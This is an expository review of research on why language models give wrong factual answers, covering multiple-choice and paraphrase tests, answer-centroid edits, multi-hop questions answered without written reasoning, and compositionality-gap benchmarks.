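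The number of options a model can rule out depends on the wrong options, and Rana doesn't say where they came from. Aníbal Ponce has a Spanish-sounding name, so a model with no information about him could still pick Argentina over Japan, Norway and Egypt. The choice would be harder if the wrong options were Chile, Peru and Uruguay. Also, if the list leaves out the model's original wrong answer, the model has to choose another, which may happen to be right.

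In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) show how much the wrong options can affect a multiple-choice score. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, who wrote various scientific papers. For papers with at most two citations, it averaged under 1% on open questions. When it chose from four lists of authors, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. The wrong lists contained random names from the same field, so a real team could stand out, for instance because its members' names all came from one country. When the wrong lists instead kept the true first author and replaced one other author with a real collaborator, the score fell to 53%.

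In another version, they made each wrong list by replacing one name in the true list with a random one from the field. The score stayed at 78%, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But if three wrong lists each change a different name, the true list shares more names with each of them than they share with one another, so a test taker could find it without knowing any of the authors.

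Xia and colleagues measured elimination more directly. Their models had to name the word that matched a definition. For the recognition test, the researchers replaced the right word on the list with the wrong word that best fitted the definition. Models chose this decoy in 27.6% to 41.2% of cases. When the right word was back on the list, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy, so fit alone doesn't explain their recognition. Under the same test, arithmetic answers also counted as recognised but not produced. A model can work out which of four numbers is the correct sum without having stored it, so Xia and colleagues don't accept recognition alone as evidence of stored knowledge.

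### Answer centroids

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has an internal state, a long list of numbers, at the position where its answer will begin. Rana recorded these states and averaged them over all the questions to which a model gave the same answer to get an answer centroid. For example, the centroid for Argentina at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B is the mean of the layer-15 states for the questions that the model answered with "Argentina", whether or not that was correct. These questions may be about people, towns or films. Rana used half of the subjects to build the centroids and the other half to test them.

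Rana reads an answer from a state by finding the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, this identified the answer the model went on to give in 32% of test questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other models have a similar jump at a single layer, which Rana calls the onset layer. It lies between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Late in the network, the nearest centroid matches the answer in 86% to 94% of cases, compared with 6% to 8% when the answers are shuffled. The jump is much smaller for sports.

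Centroids show which answer the model is about to give, whether or not it is true. When Rana built them from the true answers instead, they identified the correct answer for only 61% to 75% of questions.

To find out whether the models use the centroids, Rana edited the states of wrongly answered questions. If a model answers "Chile" where "Argentina" is right, the edit subtracts the Chile centroid from the state and adds the Argentina centroid:

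new state = old state + (centroid of the right answer − centroid of the given answer)

The model then finishes its reply as usual. At 90% of the network's depth, the edit corrected between 83% and 97% of wrong answers, depending on the model, while random edits of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. Before the onset layer, the edit corrected at most 1%. Edits are smaller in these early layers because the centroids lie closer together, but their size doesn't explain the failure. In the smallest model, Rana enlarged the early edits to 44% of the length of a typical state, and they still corrected no more than 4%.

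These results are good evidence that the direction between two centroids affects the answer, but not that the model had the right fact, because the researcher supplies the right answer when choosing the centroid. Edits towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, where the multiple-choice test classifies 94% of errors as gaps, the edit still corrected 83%.

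Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, reach a similar conclusion with a different edit. In eight models, they could read the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer from the middle layers in 23% to 42.5% of failures, depending on the model and the method of reading. Their three methods often picked out different failures and agreed on only 10% to 16%. Strengthening the right token at the final layer put it first in 83% to 92% of all failures. Readable failures were no easier to correct than the others, though they should have been if the model almost had the answer in those cases. Most of the full answers were still wrong after the edit.

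### Separating the two groups by their internal states

Rana compared three scores for telling near misses from gaps. Centroid rank is the right answer's position when the candidates are sorted by their centroids' distance from the state at the onset layer. Output rank is the right answer's position in the model's final probabilities. Confidence is the average log-probability the model gives the tokens of its own reply. Rana evaluated each score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen near miss scores better than a randomly chosen gap. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

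| Model | Centroid rank | Output rank | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

In near misses, the right answer's centroid is typically the nearest or second nearest, while in gaps its median rank is between 4 and 8. The internal state separates the groups fairly well, but the output probabilities do so slightly better in three of the four models. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that scores from internal states ranked answers more accurately than any output-based score in three models, by a relative 40% on average, but there is little sign of such an advantage on Rana's questions. Computing either rank also requires the right answer, so neither could flag a near miss for a user who doesn't know it. Confidence can be measured without the right answer, but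 it is close to useless for this purpose in two of the models.

The table also helps interpret the 6% for Llama-3.2-1B. Lucky guesses would be a random sample of gaps, with an AUC of 0.5. Even if the other near misses scored perfectly, lucky guesses could make up at most 36% of the near misses, since 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.82. Most of the near misses therefore seem to differ from the gaps. Perhaps the model usually chose by letter, which never passes, and followed the content only when one option was especially attractive. The estimate is rough because 6% of the model's errors is probably only a few dozen answers. The AUC also doesn't rule out elimination, because a Spanish-sounding name could both move the state closer to the Argentina centroid and make Argentina the most attractive option.

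### Semantic illusions and confabulations

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues use rewording instead of a list of options. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and the amount of randomness. If any attempt gives the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt, they call it a "confabulation". If the model is never right but expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the case as expressed uncertainty.

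The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim, Gal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions. Labels based on ten paraphrases mostly agreed with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8).

| Label | Share of wrong answers | Share when one instruction allows "I don't know" |
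|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

When the model was allowed to decline, it expressed uncertainty in most of the cases where it had confabulated, so here too abstention changes the mix of errors.

A right answer to a reworded question is in one way better evidence of stored knowledge than a choice from a list, because the model can't eliminate options. But the model gets many attempts, and one right answer is enough to count as knowledge. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, at least one of ten will be right 40% of the time. For one of Rana's sports questions, with ten possible answers, random guessing would succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Trivia answers are harder to guess, and Kim, Gal and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't on average make the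 right answer more probable. Even so, for the typical semantic illusion, Llama answered only about 13% of the paraphrases correctly and Gemma about 17%. Rates this low could reflect a weakly stored fact or a good guess.

A confabulation doesn't prove that the fact is absent from the model, since another paraphrase of the question might have elicited it. Testing more wordings can only reclassify errors from confabulation to semantic illusion, so Kim, Gal and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. They also note that outsiders can't verify whether a model has stored a fact that it never produces.

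The two tests can give conflicting results for the same error. If a model picks Yoko Ono from every list but never names her in answer to a paraphrase, the error is a near miss by the multiple-choice test and a confabulation by the paraphrase test. A model that names her in answer to one paraphrase but doesn't pick her from the list has made a semantic illusion by the paraphrase test, but the multiple-choice test classifies the error as a gap in knowledge.

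### Absent knowledge or failed recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, try to separate stored facts from recalled ones using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they give a model the passage that leads up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and ask it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what comes next. They call the fact encoded if the model succeeds at either task. They count a fact as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage, each correctly in more than half of its attempts. Two questions go in each direction (where did Oasis first play, and which band first played there).

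GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the one-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Many of the gaps in Rana's smallest model are therefore plausibly facts it never stored, although the models and questions differ.

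Part of the difference between encoding and recall may come from how the two are defined. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each storage task and each question. It would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time. A third of the facts would look like failures of recall, even though all the tasks and questions were equally hard. Real results on the same fact are correlated, so the effect is smaller in practice.

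Two other results are harder to explain in this way. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for most models when the questions were open-ended, but no harder in multiple choice. And in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of facts that weren't encoded. Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps a model find a fact it has stored, since none of the questions needs several steps. The encoding label does seem to reflect whether a model has stored a fact, even if a 100-word passage also gives the model some material for inference.

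Another way to look for unrecalled knowledge is to give the model a hint about the answer's form. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (not the Ruscio and Thompson paper of the same title), Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the right answer. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of errors on answers of two or more tokens. But the hint also makes guessing easier. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared right first tokens with wrong ones that were about equally likely and led to the same type of answer. Four models continued the right one more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases (chance is 50%). This is evidence of some stored knowledge across many questions, but it's too weak to show whether a model had stored the answer to any particular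 question.

Hints may also work better for words than for facts. In Xia and colleagues' English vocabulary test, giving the first letter raised the success rate to 61.6%, from 11.2% on a second try without a hint. When they gave first letters for 300 facts of other kinds, the hints recovered only 2.0% of the missing answers.

Some errors are neither near misses nor gaps in knowledge. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) describes a model that retrieves a wrong value because it stored the fact imprecisely. For example, it might store someone's birth year only as "around 1930". It could then pass a multiple-choice test with widely spaced years but fail one with neighbouring years.

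Other apparent failures of recall come from how the model words its answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before further training but got wrong afterwards, as judged by exact match. In 77.3% of cases the new answer had the wrong format or too many words, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90.0% of the lost answers. Rana's open questions are less prone to this problem because the grading accepts several names for each answer.

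## Two- and three-hop questions answered without written reasoning

Each of Rana's questions required one fact. When a question takes two or three hops, an error at any of them can produce a wrong answer, and a model that has to answer immediately leaves no reasoning trace to show where it went wrong. Around the start of 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a dataset of such questions to test how far language models can follow a chain of facts without writing anything down. One of them is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" Technetium is element 43, and the 1943 prize went to George de Hevesy. The model has to reply with the name alone, and "1943, so George de Hevesy" would count as wrong.

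### How the questions are chained

Greenblatt usually starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. He puts that number, X, into a template that asks for, say, the Xth state to join the union, the element with atomic number X, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + X. A third hop can ask for the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or for the year or day of the month when the winner was born. Some of these answers are also numbers, so they can go into another template. Other questions give the first number directly, as in the motto of the 35th state to join the union, and so have one hop fewer. He never uses the same type of template twice in one question, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of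 oxygen.

He chose templates with many possible answers, so that a model that always gave the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Without this limit, a model that can't follow the chain could still score well, for example by answering "Europe" whenever a question asked for the continent where a laureate was born. The same limit applies to the intermediate values. If most first hops led to the same number, a model could assume that number and get the rest right.

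A model can also skip a hop by association, for example if it links any question about Imagine to "Yoko Ono". Greenblatt tried to pick facts that have little to do with each other. He also left out steps that a model may treat as a single name. "The 17th US president" appears next to "Andrew Johnson" in so many texts that a question about that president's birthday takes only one real hop. The technetium question may still combine related facts, because de Hevesy won his prize for work on radioactive tracers and a form of technetium is now the most widely used tracer in medical imaging. Shortcuts don't seem to help much over the whole dataset, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model that is presumably decent at guessing, did very badly on the two-hop questions.

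### Results with and without filler tokens

Greenblatt ran the questions with and without filler tokens, which are meaningless text placed between the question and the answer. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. The model still writes no reasoning, but it can use the extra tokens for computation before it answers. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The gains on multi-hop factual questions were mostly larger.

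| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly, apparently with the prompt that gave it the best results. Every model scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions.

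Missing facts explain few of Claude Opus 4.5's failures. The model answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Greenblatt reports this check only for Opus 4.5, so many of GPT-4's errors may come from missing facts.

Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply for it and counted any response that still included reasoning as incorrect. Some of Gemini's recorded failures may therefore not be wrong answers, and an error table would need a separate row for them. Gemini may also have reasoned without the interface reporting it. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated its scores at a bit under 10%.

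The gap between the two models also depends on which facts the questions use. On a smaller set of better-known facts, with only states and elements in the second hop, Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31%, and Gemini scored 53% instead of 60%. Greenblatt suggests, with low confidence, that the gap changed because Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners.

He lists ten three-hop questions that Gemini got wrong and ten that it got right, but he doesn't give the wrong answers or classify the errors, and he sees no strong pattern. There may be a weak pattern in how the questions identify Oscar winners. Four of the ten failed questions use the number of the ceremony, while all the Oscar questions in the other ten use the year of the film. A ceremony number may require an extra step, finding the ceremony's year, that the hop count leaves out. But a split this uneven would occur by chance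 about 9% of the time.

Greenblatt looked at the size of the errors in a related task, in which Gemini had to add up the answers to several one-hop questions. With six numbers, 75% of its totals were within ten of the right one, although the median total was 288. The totals tended to be too low, especially with three or four numbers, and he wonders whether the model sometimes skips one. With six numbers, the average number added is about 48, so skipping one could explain many of the large errors but few of the small ones.

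### Later models

Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on Greenblatt's dataset. Two posts about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, suggest that it would do much better than Gemini 3 Pro. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (CoT is chain of thought, meaning written reasoning) reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 63% of 1,000 lookup questions with up to ten hops, and Astra answered all of them correctly. However, the post lists the task under abstract reasoning, and the task's name suggests that the prompt supplies the facts. Greenblatt tried something similar with Opus 4.5, giving it tables of every possible value for each hop. When he also repeated the question and the tables, the model made no mistakes on two- or three-hop questions. Looking up supplied facts in sequence is evidently much easier for these models than recalling each one.

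*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tests recall with 24 new prompts, each run at least 20 times. One prompt asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To identify the inventor, the model needs to know which river flows through Einstein's birthplace, which capital lies on that river, and which inventor that capital's airport is named after. Other versions of the prompt replace the first steps with their answers.

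| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The birth city of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Supplying "Ulm" raised Astra's accuracy by 42 points, although the model can surely name Einstein's birthplace when asked directly. The eight-point difference between Ulm and the Danube is too small to interpret with 50 runs. Shortening a question shows where the difficulty begins, but it both gives the model a fact and leaves it fewer steps. Astra may often have failed to retrieve Ulm, or it may have retrieved Ulm too late in its network to complete a later step. The wrong answers might help distinguish these explanations, but the post reports only percentages.

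### One wrong answer, several possible slips

If a model answers the technetium question with "Otto Hahn", who won the chemistry prize for 1944, it has made a same-category error that could come from either hop. It may have given technetium the atomic number 44, which belongs to its neighbour ruthenium, and then correctly named the laureate for 1944. Or it may have found the right number and year but wrongly dated Hahn's prize to 1943. It may also have added wrongly. Another possibility is that it did not follow the chain at all and produced Hahn's name by association, because he discovered nuclear fission, which produces technetium.

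Two follow-up questions narrow this down.

| Atomic number of technetium? | Winner of the 1943 chemistry prize? | Where the failure probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | George de Hevesy | First hop |
| 43 | Otto Hahn | Second hop |
| 44 | Otto Hahn | Either; ask who won the 1944 prize |
| 43 | George de Hevesy | In using the facts together |

In the third row, if the model also names Hahn for 1944, its mistake about technetium is enough to explain the original answer. The wording of the second question matters because "Who won in 1944?" has two defensible answers. The Nobel committee held back the 1943 prize, which de Hevesy received in 1944, and Hahn received the 1944 prize in 1945.

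The last row is the compositionality gap, in which a model answers the one-hop questions correctly but fails on the combined question. More one-hop questions won't show which hop failed, but a researcher can replace one hop and keep the question combined. "What US state was number (atomic number of technetium) to join the union?" keeps the first hop. Idaho was the 43rd state and Wyoming the 44th, so the answer "Wyoming" would suggest an error in the first hop. To keep the second hop instead, the researcher could ask who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the painter Vermeer's age at death, which is also 43. If the model answers "Otto Hahn" again, the error is more likely in the second hop. Each question needs several runs, in case the model is guessing.

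### Sorting answers against the reference chain

A researcher can sort the stored answers by rule without access to the model. The reference chain here is technetium, 43, 1943, George de Hevesy. A program can look up any answer outside this chain in lists of elements and prize winners.

| Answer | What the program finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 43, or 1943 | A value on the chain | The model completed the first hop and stopped |
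| Otto Stern | The physics laureate for 1943 | Right year, wrong prize |
| Otto Hahn | The chemistry laureate for 1944 | A slip of one in either hop, or an association |
| Marie Curie | The chemistry laureate for 1911 | Probably a guess |
| Ruthenium | An element | A misread question |

A count by category would treat "Otto Stern" and "Otto Hahn" alike because both are scientists with a Nobel Prize, but only Stern's name is evidence that the model got as far as 1943. To find such differences, the program has to work backwards from the wrong answer to the number that would have produced it. This works well for most of Greenblatt's templates because they are simple tables, but it can fail. If a model took technetium for element 42, it would look for the 1942 chemistry laureate, but no chemistry prize was awarded for that year, so its answer would probably look like a guess.

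Working backwards is more useful with many questions. If a model's answers are one step off whenever technetium comes first, whatever the second hop is, the fault is probably in the first hop. If they are one step off whenever the question ends with the chemistry prize, the fault is probably in the second hop.

A three-hop question has two bridges, so when a model gives one of them as its answer, the answer also shows how many hops the model completed. Suppose the question asks for the motto of the state whose place in the order of admission to the Union equals the atomic number of selenium. The answer "34" means that the model stopped after one hop, and "Kansas" means that it stopped after two.

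A program can misclassify some of these errors. In the Imagine question, the bridge "John Lennon" is also a person, so a program that checks the category before the bridge will count that answer as a same-category error. When the bridge and the final answer are both numbers, a wrong guess can match the bridge by chance. If the question asks for a day of the month and the bridge is 17, about one blind guess in 31 will look as if the model stopped early. And because Greenblatt's models have to answer at once, a reply that begins with "1943" could be either a stop at the bridge or the start of forbidden written reasoning. The program would need the rest of the reply to distinguish them.

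### What hidden states add

Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of Gemini or Claude, but they can inspect those of models with downloadable weights. Rana's answer centroids show which answer a model is about to give. To find out which hop failed, researchers look for the intermediate values instead. They can do this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer to show which token that state makes most likely.

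Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used it on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as the models processed filler tokens. In one task, the models had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers placed dots between the question and the answer, and at each dot and layer they counted how often the highest-ranked number was exactly the first fact, the second fact or the sum. When the model answered correctly, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts still appeared but the sum did not. On this reading, the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

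The same method might show which hop failed in the Otto Hahn example. If the states indicate 43 and the model still says "Hahn", the second hop probably failed. If they indicate 44, the first probably did. But Brauer and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that the model had retrieved both facts every time it answered wrongly. It also concerns two facts that the model can look up in parallel, whereas in a chain the second lookup depends on the first. Failing to find a value in the states is also weak evidence that the lookup failed. Without filler, the two facts were only weakly readable even when the model got the sum right, so a model can evidently use a number that the logit lens hardly shows.

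The model may not use a value that can be read from its stored states. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. They copied the stored states at 100 dots from one question to the other. The answer to the question the states came from rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11 among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The states at the dots therefore affect the answer but usually don't determine it alone.

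### Back-patching and the type of bridge

The idea that models often find the bridge and then fail comes from 2024 work on smaller models. Biran and colleagues copied internal states from the Imagine question and others like it into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the state contained. At the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine", John Lennon tended to appear in the early layers, and the second hop started only in later ones. The bridge also appeared in many of the failures. They suggested that the second hop had started too late in these cases, in layers that no longer held the fact the model needed.

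They tested this with back-patching, which takes a state from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier one and reruns the network from there, so that the second hop has more layers to work with. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one such patch produced the right one. This is better evidence of stored knowledge than Rana's edits, because the researcher never tells the model which answer is right. But a failure counts as repaired if any patch works, and a network with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. Some patches could produce the right answer by chance, particularly if it is a common one such as a large country. The 66% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of failures that occurred because the second hop started too late.

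Models' success rate depends heavily on the kind of bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built SOCRATES, a dataset of questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They removed questions whose first entity and final answer might have appeared together in the training data, since a model could connect them directly. Among questions whose separate facts they knew, the best models correctly answered 80% when the bridge was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. The bridge could also be read from the models' internal states more often for the kinds of question they answered well.

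The bridge is a number in seven of the ten two-hop questions that Greenblatt gives as random examples. If numbers are as difficult as the years in SOCRATES, those questions are hard, and Gemini's 60% is more impressive than it looks. Either way, a model's score on two-hop questions depends partly on which bridges the dataset uses.

Facts that a model learned late can be even harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts to rule out shortcuts. The models could recall each fact but combined two invented ones no better than chance. They succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training, so the artificial training may partly explain the failures.

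### Does the bridge come first?

In 2026, two groups revised the account that models resolve the bridge entity in early layers and the second hop in later ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute it for longer chains. They used questions with up to four hops and looked for the earliest layer at which each entity became readable in two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions the bridge came first, as Biran and colleagues had found. But on four-hop questions in Llama, the final answer, read at the end of the question, appeared at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge, which was read at the subject's name and appeared at layer 5.6.

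Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't work through the hops strictly in order. They propose that the early layers activate many loosely related entities at once, including possible final answers, and that later layers select one. When a model can recall each fact separately but still fails the question, they attribute the failure either to early layers activating the entities from later hops too weakly or to later layers failing to single out the right one. If this is correct, the first hop whose answer is missing from the model's internal states on a three- or four-hop question may not be the one where the model went wrong.

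The early answers could be guesses rather than recall, however. Liu and colleagues measured the order only on questions that the models answered correctly. If a question asks for a country, a model may favour a well-known country from the start, and in the correct cases this first guess will often be the right answer. They did show that disturbing the early states at the end of the question affects the final answer. The effect was strong in GPT-J and much weaker in Llama, the better model, as one would expect if weaker models rely more on a first guess.

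Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, keep the order of events but explain the failures differently. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented symbols, teaching it every individual fact but only some two-hop combinations. The network solved new combinations if the second fact had appeared in training as a second hop. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training went on. The lower layers formed the bridge correctly in both cases. On one-hop questions, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up facts from a bridge when those facts are taught only on their own.

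On this account, a model can answer both follow-up questions about technetium and the 1943 prize correctly, have 43 in its internal states, and still fail at the second hop. The label "failed to combine the facts" would be true but would not show that the fault lies with one of them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the second hop was the weak point by training only the upper layers on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The network then did much better on the combinations it had failed, although this training included no two-hop questions.

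An eight-layer network is very different from GPT-6 Astra, but even models about a hundred times the network's size can be poor at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. Each two-hop question gave three people's birth years, followed by three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and then asked about one of these people. Guessing gets a third of the questions right. The best models got about half right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text accompanied the question. When models are this weak at the task, asking which hop failed may reveal little.

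Zhang and colleagues also found that a looped network, which sends its internal states through the same layers a second time, could solve all the types of combination. Looping resembles a back-patch built into the model, because the bridge re-enters the layers that look up facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is also a looped model and suggests this as a reason for its results on long chains. OpenAI attributes those results to a generally more capable model. The two explanations would be hard to separate without a version of Astra that lacks the loop.

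## Checking the separate facts before blaming their combination

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) compute the gap by taking the combined questions whose separate hops a model gets right and finding the share it still gets wrong.

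Newer models were tested for the gap on four tasks, one of which is finding the birth year of a book's author. The gap shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Strict scoring may have widened the gap. In the task of giving a word's opposite in Spanish, for example, exact matching accepts only "auténtico" for "bogus", although "genuino" would also be right.

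*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 two-hop chains. Each model answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. In their errors, the models typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

### The double gate

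A model may get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another, but the compositionality gap is calculated as if one right answer proved that the model knows the fact. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts correctly 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, and never makes a mistake in combining them. Even when it has answered both single-fact questions correctly, it would fail the combined question 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. Its compositionality gap would therefore be 36%, entirely because of errors in recall.

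*Composition Collapse*, published in May 2026, adds a check for this. Its 390 questions are about the dates and order of historical events and draw on 79 facts, each with four wordings. An invented question of the same kind is "Which came first, the release of 'Imagine' or the first moon landing?" The procedure, called a double gate, would work as follows:

1. The model dates each event in response to four different wordings. All eight answers must be right.
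2. The model answers each sub-question on its own, in the form that matches the main question. Both answers must be right.
3. The model answers the main question.

Lennon released the song in 1971, two years after the landing. If the model passes both gates and then answers "Imagine", the error is a residual composition failure. If it dates the song to 1975 in even one wording, the question is left out of the count, whatever the model answers in the third step.

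For questions that need d facts, the rate of residual composition failure is

R(d) = |E_d| / |G_d|

G_d is the set of questions that pass both gates, and E_d is the set of those that the model answers wrongly. The invented question would be in G₂, and also in E₂ if the model answers "Imagine". If 24 other questions passed and the model got two of them wrong, the rate would then be 3/25, or 12%.

The scoring guidelines accept a year that is off by one, so in this example a model that dates both events to 1970 would pass the gates even though it has no basis for ordering them. The benchmark's two-fact questions avoid this problem because their events are more than 50 years apart.

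Failing a gate doesn't prove that a fact is missing, either. Three base models, which have had no training in following instructions, gave stable answers to at most 14% of the fact questions, and the researchers conclude that these models lack the knowledge. One of them, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.0%, while DeepHermes-3, which builds on Llama 3, scored 88.0%. Llama-3-8B has surely learned the date of the moon landing, so it more likely failed because the prompt requires a strict format with tags.

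### Equal knowledge, unequal failure

The main result compares three models with nearly equal factual stability on the two-fact questions. The last column adds exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Main training method | Stable facts | Failures after both gates | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for verified answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human feedback | 89.9% | 3 of 25 | 12% | 3–31% |
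| DeepHermes-3-8B | Imitation of reasoning traces | 88.0% | 9 of 19 | 47% | 24–71% |

If Qwen3 and DeepHermes were equally good at these questions, a difference at least this large would occur about once in a thousand comparisons. The difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 could easily be chance, since one at least as large would occur about a quarter of the time. Both estimates somewhat overstate the evidence for a difference, because the questions share facts and so aren't independent. The models also passed the gates on different questions, so their rates are measured on different sets of questions.

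The difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes varies widely across the same paper's three other question sets. It is 16 points on 360 simple questions, 37 points on a harder set about dates, and only 3 points on a set that mixes science with history (21% against 24%). Qwen3 seems better at combining dates, but the 47-point difference is a poor guide to its advantage elsewhere.

### More facts, more training

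With more facts, failure becomes the usual outcome. The table shows the rates for Qwen2.5 before and after the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers to the combined questions.

| Facts in the question | Before training | After training on 2 and 4 facts | After longer training on 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 24.5% | 7.8% |
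| 6 | 78.9% | 59.5% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 74.2% | 36.0% |

The fact counts are approximate. A question about which of four events fell between two others counts as a four-fact question but requires six dates, and the four-fact row also includes questions labelled as having seven facts. This helps explain why the failure rate jumps from 12% on two-fact questions to 70% on four-fact questions. If a four-fact question were equivalent to two independent two-fact questions, the model would fail 1 − 0.88² = 23% of the time.

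The failure rate also depends on the task. On four-fact questions, Qwen3 failed 38% of those that ask which event came after another, 41% of those about an interval, and 93% of those that ask for a complete ranking. Four events have 24 possible orders, and one misplaced event makes the whole ranking wrong.

Unreliable knowledge explains few of these failures. If the researchers had checked only the sub-questions, as earlier work did, the overall failure rates would have been 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. The largest increase for any group of questions would have been 11.4 points. The check across wordings removes 15% to 44% of the questions that pass the sub-question check. This makes the failure count more accurate, but most of the failures remain.

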